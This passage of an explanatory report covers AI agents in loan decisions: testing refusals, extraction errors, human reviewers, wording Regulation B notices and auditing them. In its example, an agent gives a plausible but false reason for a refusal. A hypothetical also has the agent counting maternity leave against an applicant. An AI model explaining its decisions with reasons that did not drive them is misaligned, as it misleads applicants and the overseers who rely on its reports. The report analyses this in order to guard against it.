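| Tested denial | Statistically, for the factors it tested | Little flexibility, but the model must stay available for tests | About $36 per refusal in the example |
| Human decision | Well, if the underwriter really reviews the file | Speed and consistency | About $25 for half an hour at an assumed $50 an hour |

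On these figures, testing a machine's refusal costs more than paying a person to make the decision. A lender could test more cheaply with fewer runs, but it would be less sure of the reasons that had a smaller effect on the decision.

### Checking what the model extracts

The extraction-only design still depends on a language model reading documents correctly. If the model copies the wrong income, the program will apply the right rule to it, and the notice will accurately state the reason for a mistaken decision.

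Output in the right format can still be wrong. In *ExtractBench* (2026), six models extracted data from 35 documents, and about 73% of the fields were correct when the output was properly formatted. A two-page pay slip should be easier, since some of those documents had hundreds of fields. Dates need particular care. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that commercial systems read the amounts on bank checks well in tests, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 686 wrong dates and 304 right ones because it picked up almost anything on the page that looked like a date. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) lists the same confusion among the recurring errors of a group of models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A loan file is full of hire dates, pay dates and statement dates, so a model could use the wrong one when calculating an employment gap.

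Small error rates also add up. If a model gets each field right 99% of the time and a file has 20 fields, about 18% of files will contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent.

Some documents can be checked with arithmetic. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) uses the fact that the columns in government accounts must add up to the printed totals. A pay slip can be checked the same way, because gross pay minus deductions must equal net pay. If the applicant's pay slip showed $4,600 gross and $700 in deductions, the program could match the $3,900 net to the deposits and calculate the ratio on $4,600. The ratio would be 42.5%, and the applicant would not need a compensating factor.

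The lender also has to keep judgments out of the fields. A field can hold "last day at previous job" because that is a fact another reader can check. If a field holds "employment stable: no" and the lender feeds it into a rule, the language model is again deciding whether to refuse the applicant.

### What lenders lose with a simple model

Recent tests suggest that lenders may lose little or no predictive accuracy by using a model they can explain, though they often assume otherwise. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, trained three kinds of model on LendingClub loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, logistic regression scored 0.665, a gradient-boosted XGBoost model 0.669 and an explainable boosting machine 0.674. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve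 for each factor and adds up the results, so a lender can compare an applicant with a benchmark on each factor, as it would with a scorecard. Ten of the 87 inputs were enough to match the full models.

Pratama and Tseng also found little gain from adding complexity beyond a random forest, a common method that averages many decision trees. At the chosen cutoff, a combination of five models caught only six more of the 1,422 borrowers who defaulted than the random forest did. A random forest is itself hard to explain, so this test doesn't show that a scorecard would have done as well.

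Plain logistic regression sometimes performs worse than more complex models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) found that it trailed XGBoost by about 0.056 on Taiwanese credit data. A lender should therefore compare several explainable models on its own loans before accepting either a complex model or a weak scorecard.

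### The case for a language model's judgment

Lenders have a stronger case for using language models when an applicant has a thin file, meaning little or no credit history, or when the evidence is in letters and irregular documents that scorecards don't use. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) reviews several studies in which text helped predict default, including one where even short descriptions made a significant difference.

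Language models can also save labor. The system in *LendNova* (2026) reads raw credit records as text, which avoids much of the usual data preparation, and it scored 3.63% lower than an industry model on the standard accuracy measure. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes a model tuned for mortgage approvals that performed almost as well as XGBoost and better than GPT-5. Underwriters and consumers preferred its explanations to those of an untuned model, which shows that the explanations read well but doesn't establish that they were true.

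Untuned language models can predict repayment very badly. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model given a borrower's profile and a simple prompt scored 50.5%, where guessing would score 50%. Other setups did better, but none of these language models outperformed the best ordinary model, so the case for using them depends on saved labor and on applicants whom ordinary models can't assess.

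Those applicants may also get the worst explanations. Kanziga and colleagues combined a scorecard with a machine-learned correction, which is hard to explain, and measured how much each prediction depended on the correction. In data from four East African countries, people with no more than primary education were 32 percentage points more likely than others to be in the group whose predictions depended most on it, and rural people were 18 points more likely than urban people. The model predicted who had a bank account, not who would default, so the result is only suggestive for lending.

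A lender can keep part of the benefit without letting the language model make the credit decision. The model could extract "24 months of rent paid on time" from the bank statements of an applicant with little credit history, and the lender could add that field to its scorecard after checking that it predicts repayment.

### Whether reviewers really review

In the human-decision design, the notice gives the underwriter's reasons, which are useful only if the underwriter forms their own view. Several experiments suggest that people often go along with a machine. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and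 others from one that favored men and Germans. Participants followed both equally often, although the researchers had warned them that relying on the second could lead them to discriminate. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough. The participants earned only a few euros, so they had less reason to be careful than a real underwriter.

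Explanations may not help reviewers catch mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which was not about lending, people overrode wrong AI advice 40% of the time without an explanation and 38% with one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra work. In a loan file, accepting a refusal takes one click, while disputing the income figure means opening the bank data.

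The best evidence from a working lender is mixed. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 small business loans at a Chinese company where an AI recommends a decision and terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant for about half an hour and writes down the reasons for the final decision. By the researchers' estimate, the officers raised the average profit per loan from 12,109 to 13,153 yuan, but reduced the value of about 43% of the loans. They did best when they used information the AI lacked, such as whether the borrower's family would help, and worse at peak hours. They often changed the amount and interest rate, but rarely rejected a loan that the AI had approved. The company could not keep records of rejected applications, so nobody knows how often the officers simply accepted a refusal, which is what matters for notices.

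Reviewers help most when they intervene selectively. In Arizona State University's interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu described a field experiment in which loan evaluators improved on an accurate algorithm by correcting a small number of its mistakes, while frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the factors behind a recommendation didn't disagree much more often, but they chose better cases to disagree on, typically ones where those factors seemed to contradict each other. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), however, cites evidence that most lender overrides are no better than random or favor already advantaged groups.

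In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) gave 150 loan specialists a yes or no from an AI, its exact risk estimate, or no AI help. Those given a yes or no were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the estimate and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. A lender interested only in accuracy might therefore show its underwriters a bare recommendation, but an underwriter who followed it would not know the reasons for it. The applications in the experiment contained nothing useful that the AI had missed, but a letter or a phone call might contain something it had.

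A lender that wants the underwriter's own reasons can have the agent present facts and their sources without a recommendation, and ask the underwriter to record the reasons before seeing the agent's view. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which tested the procedure on notices. The underwriter also needs time. TechDispatch (2025), a data protection publication, recommends giving reviewers enough time and training, and warns against using them to take responsibility for a system's failures.

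### Writing the notice for the example

If the lender mailed the agent's own words, the applicant might read, "After a full review, we are unable to approve your loan because of an insufficient length of credit history." This reason is specific and clear but false, since the agent refused 95% of the time in the replays whether the oldest account was three or fifteen years old.

"Your application did not meet our standards" is true, but Regulation B expressly rejects it because it gives the applicant no reason at all.

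A sound version would be:

> We cannot approve your request to borrow $12,000 over 36 months. Our principal reasons are:
>
> 1. Excessive obligations in relation to income. We compared your monthly debt payments of $1,954, including this loan, with the $3,900 a month that reaches your bank account.
> 2. A three-month gap in your employment.
>
> If any of this is wrong, please contact us at the address below.

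The lender would add its name and address, the passage on discrimination, and the disclosures about the credit report and bank data.

The notice lists the two reasons that mattered most in the replays, with the larger first. The three findings together raised the denial rate by 90 points, and the overdrafts accounted for only about 7 of those. Listing the overdrafts would be accurate, but the applicant might think they mattered as much as the debts. Another entry on the sample form, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", would mislead the applicant, because the problem is the existing debts. The new payment alone would take only 11.1% of even the lower income.

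"Unable to verify income" would be accurate only if the mismatch between the form and the deposits had led to the refusal. The sound notice depends on the agent still refusing about 95% of the time when the lender replayed the file with both figures at $3,900. If the refusal rate had fallen to 40%, the mismatch would have been the main cause, and "unable to verify income" would be the right reason.

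Regulation B doesn't require the dollar figures, but they let the applicant see that the ratio was based on take-home pay. If the lender notices the mistake first, it should recalculate the ratio and reconsider the loan instead of mailing the notice.

### Reasons the form lacks and reasons the law forbids

The CFPB's sample form has three entries about employment: its length, whether it is temporary or irregular, and whether the lender could verify it. None describes a past gap in employment. An applicant who now has a permanent job would read "temporary or irregular employment" as an error about that job. The lender should write "gap in employment" under "other" or add that reason to its own checklist.

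The problem is more serious when the law forbids the actual reason. Suppose the applicant's letter had explained that the gap was maternity leave. The lender could replay the file with the same dates but a different explanation, such as a factory closure. If the denial rate fell from 95% to 60%, the agent would have counted the maternity leave against her. The lender would then be concealing the reason if it wrote "gap in employment" on the notice, and admitting to sex discrimination if it wrote "maternity leave."

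Neither wording fixes the refusal. The lender has to withdraw it, have someone decide again without that sentence, and check how the agent treated other applicants who mentioned pregnancy, divorce or public assistance. The 2026 changes to Regulation B don't help the lender, because they concern neutral criteria and this criterion is not neutral.

### Letting a model phrase the reasons

Once the lender has established the reasons, a language model can turn them into readable sentences. Geng and colleagues gave three models a ranked list of factors 3,000 times in total and asked them to return it. The models made one mistake, changing late payments "in past 2 years" to "in past 2 months". In a notice, that mistake would make an applicant who last paid late a year ago think the credit file was wrong.

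The same models were poor at choosing reasons. When asked to name the four main factors behind a score, they got between 6% and 23% right on average. With two worked examples in the prompt, the best result was 52%, or about two of the four.

The lender should therefore fix the list of reasons before the model writes anything and check the text afterward, as Pratama and Tseng recommend. For the sound notice above, a program could confirm that the text gives both reasons and no others, and that $1,954 and $3,900 match the log. If the text fails the check, the lender can send the list of reasons instead.

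### When no reason holds up

Sometimes the tests don't support any reason, for example when the agent refuses someone who has none of the three findings. The lender can't write "other: automated decision", because that names no factor, and it can't use the agent's explanation, because it failed the test.

The lender should instead send the file to an underwriter who doesn't know that the agent refused it. An underwriter who knows may look for a reason to justify the refusal and find one. If the underwriter approves the loan, the applicant never hears about the agent's refusal, and if not, the notice gives the underwriter's reasons. At half an hour each, reviewing 500 such refusals takes 250 hours.

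The 30-day limit keeps running in the meantime. If the application was complete on March 2 and the lender tests the refusal the same week, the underwriter has most of the month before the notice is due on April 1. If the lender tests in batches at the end of each month, the underwriter may have almost no time left.

### Auditing the notices

A lender that can't test every notice can test a random sample. A notice is wrong if it gives a reason that made no real difference or leaves out a principal one. Suppose the lender sends 40,000 denials a year, tests 300 at random and finds no wrong notice. That does not mean that there are none. The highest error rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, solves:

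(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

If the lender finds no errors in a sample of 300 notices, it can be 95% confident only that no more than about 1% of all the notices, or 400 of the 40,000, were wrong. If 1% were wrong, a sample of 300 would include none of the wrong ones about 5% of the time.

If the sample contains one wrong notice, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or some 630 notices. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, or 40 notices, the lender would have to test about 3,000 files and find no wrong notices. At $36 each, 300 tests cost $10,800, 3,000 cost $108,000, and all 40,000 would cost $1.44 million.

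These limits assume that the test catches every wrong notice in the sample. If it catches only 80%, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with up to about 500 wrong notices instead of 400.

An overall sample with no errors can also miss a problem in a small group. Suppose 800 of the refused applicants had sent letters, and the language model had the most discretion in those files. A random sample of 300 from all refused applicants would include only about six of them. Even if all six notices were right, the error rate in that group could be as high as 39%. If the lender tested 300 of the 800 separately and found no errors, that upper limit would fall below 1%. The lender also needs a new sample whenever it changes the language model or its instructions, because the old sample came from a system that no longer makes the decisions.

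Regulation B requires a lender that discovers an error in a notice to correct it as soon as possible. The lender should send that applicant the right reasons, then search for other notices that gave the same false reason. If the agent wrote "insufficient length of credit history" for one applicant whose history didn't affect the decision, it probably did so for others.
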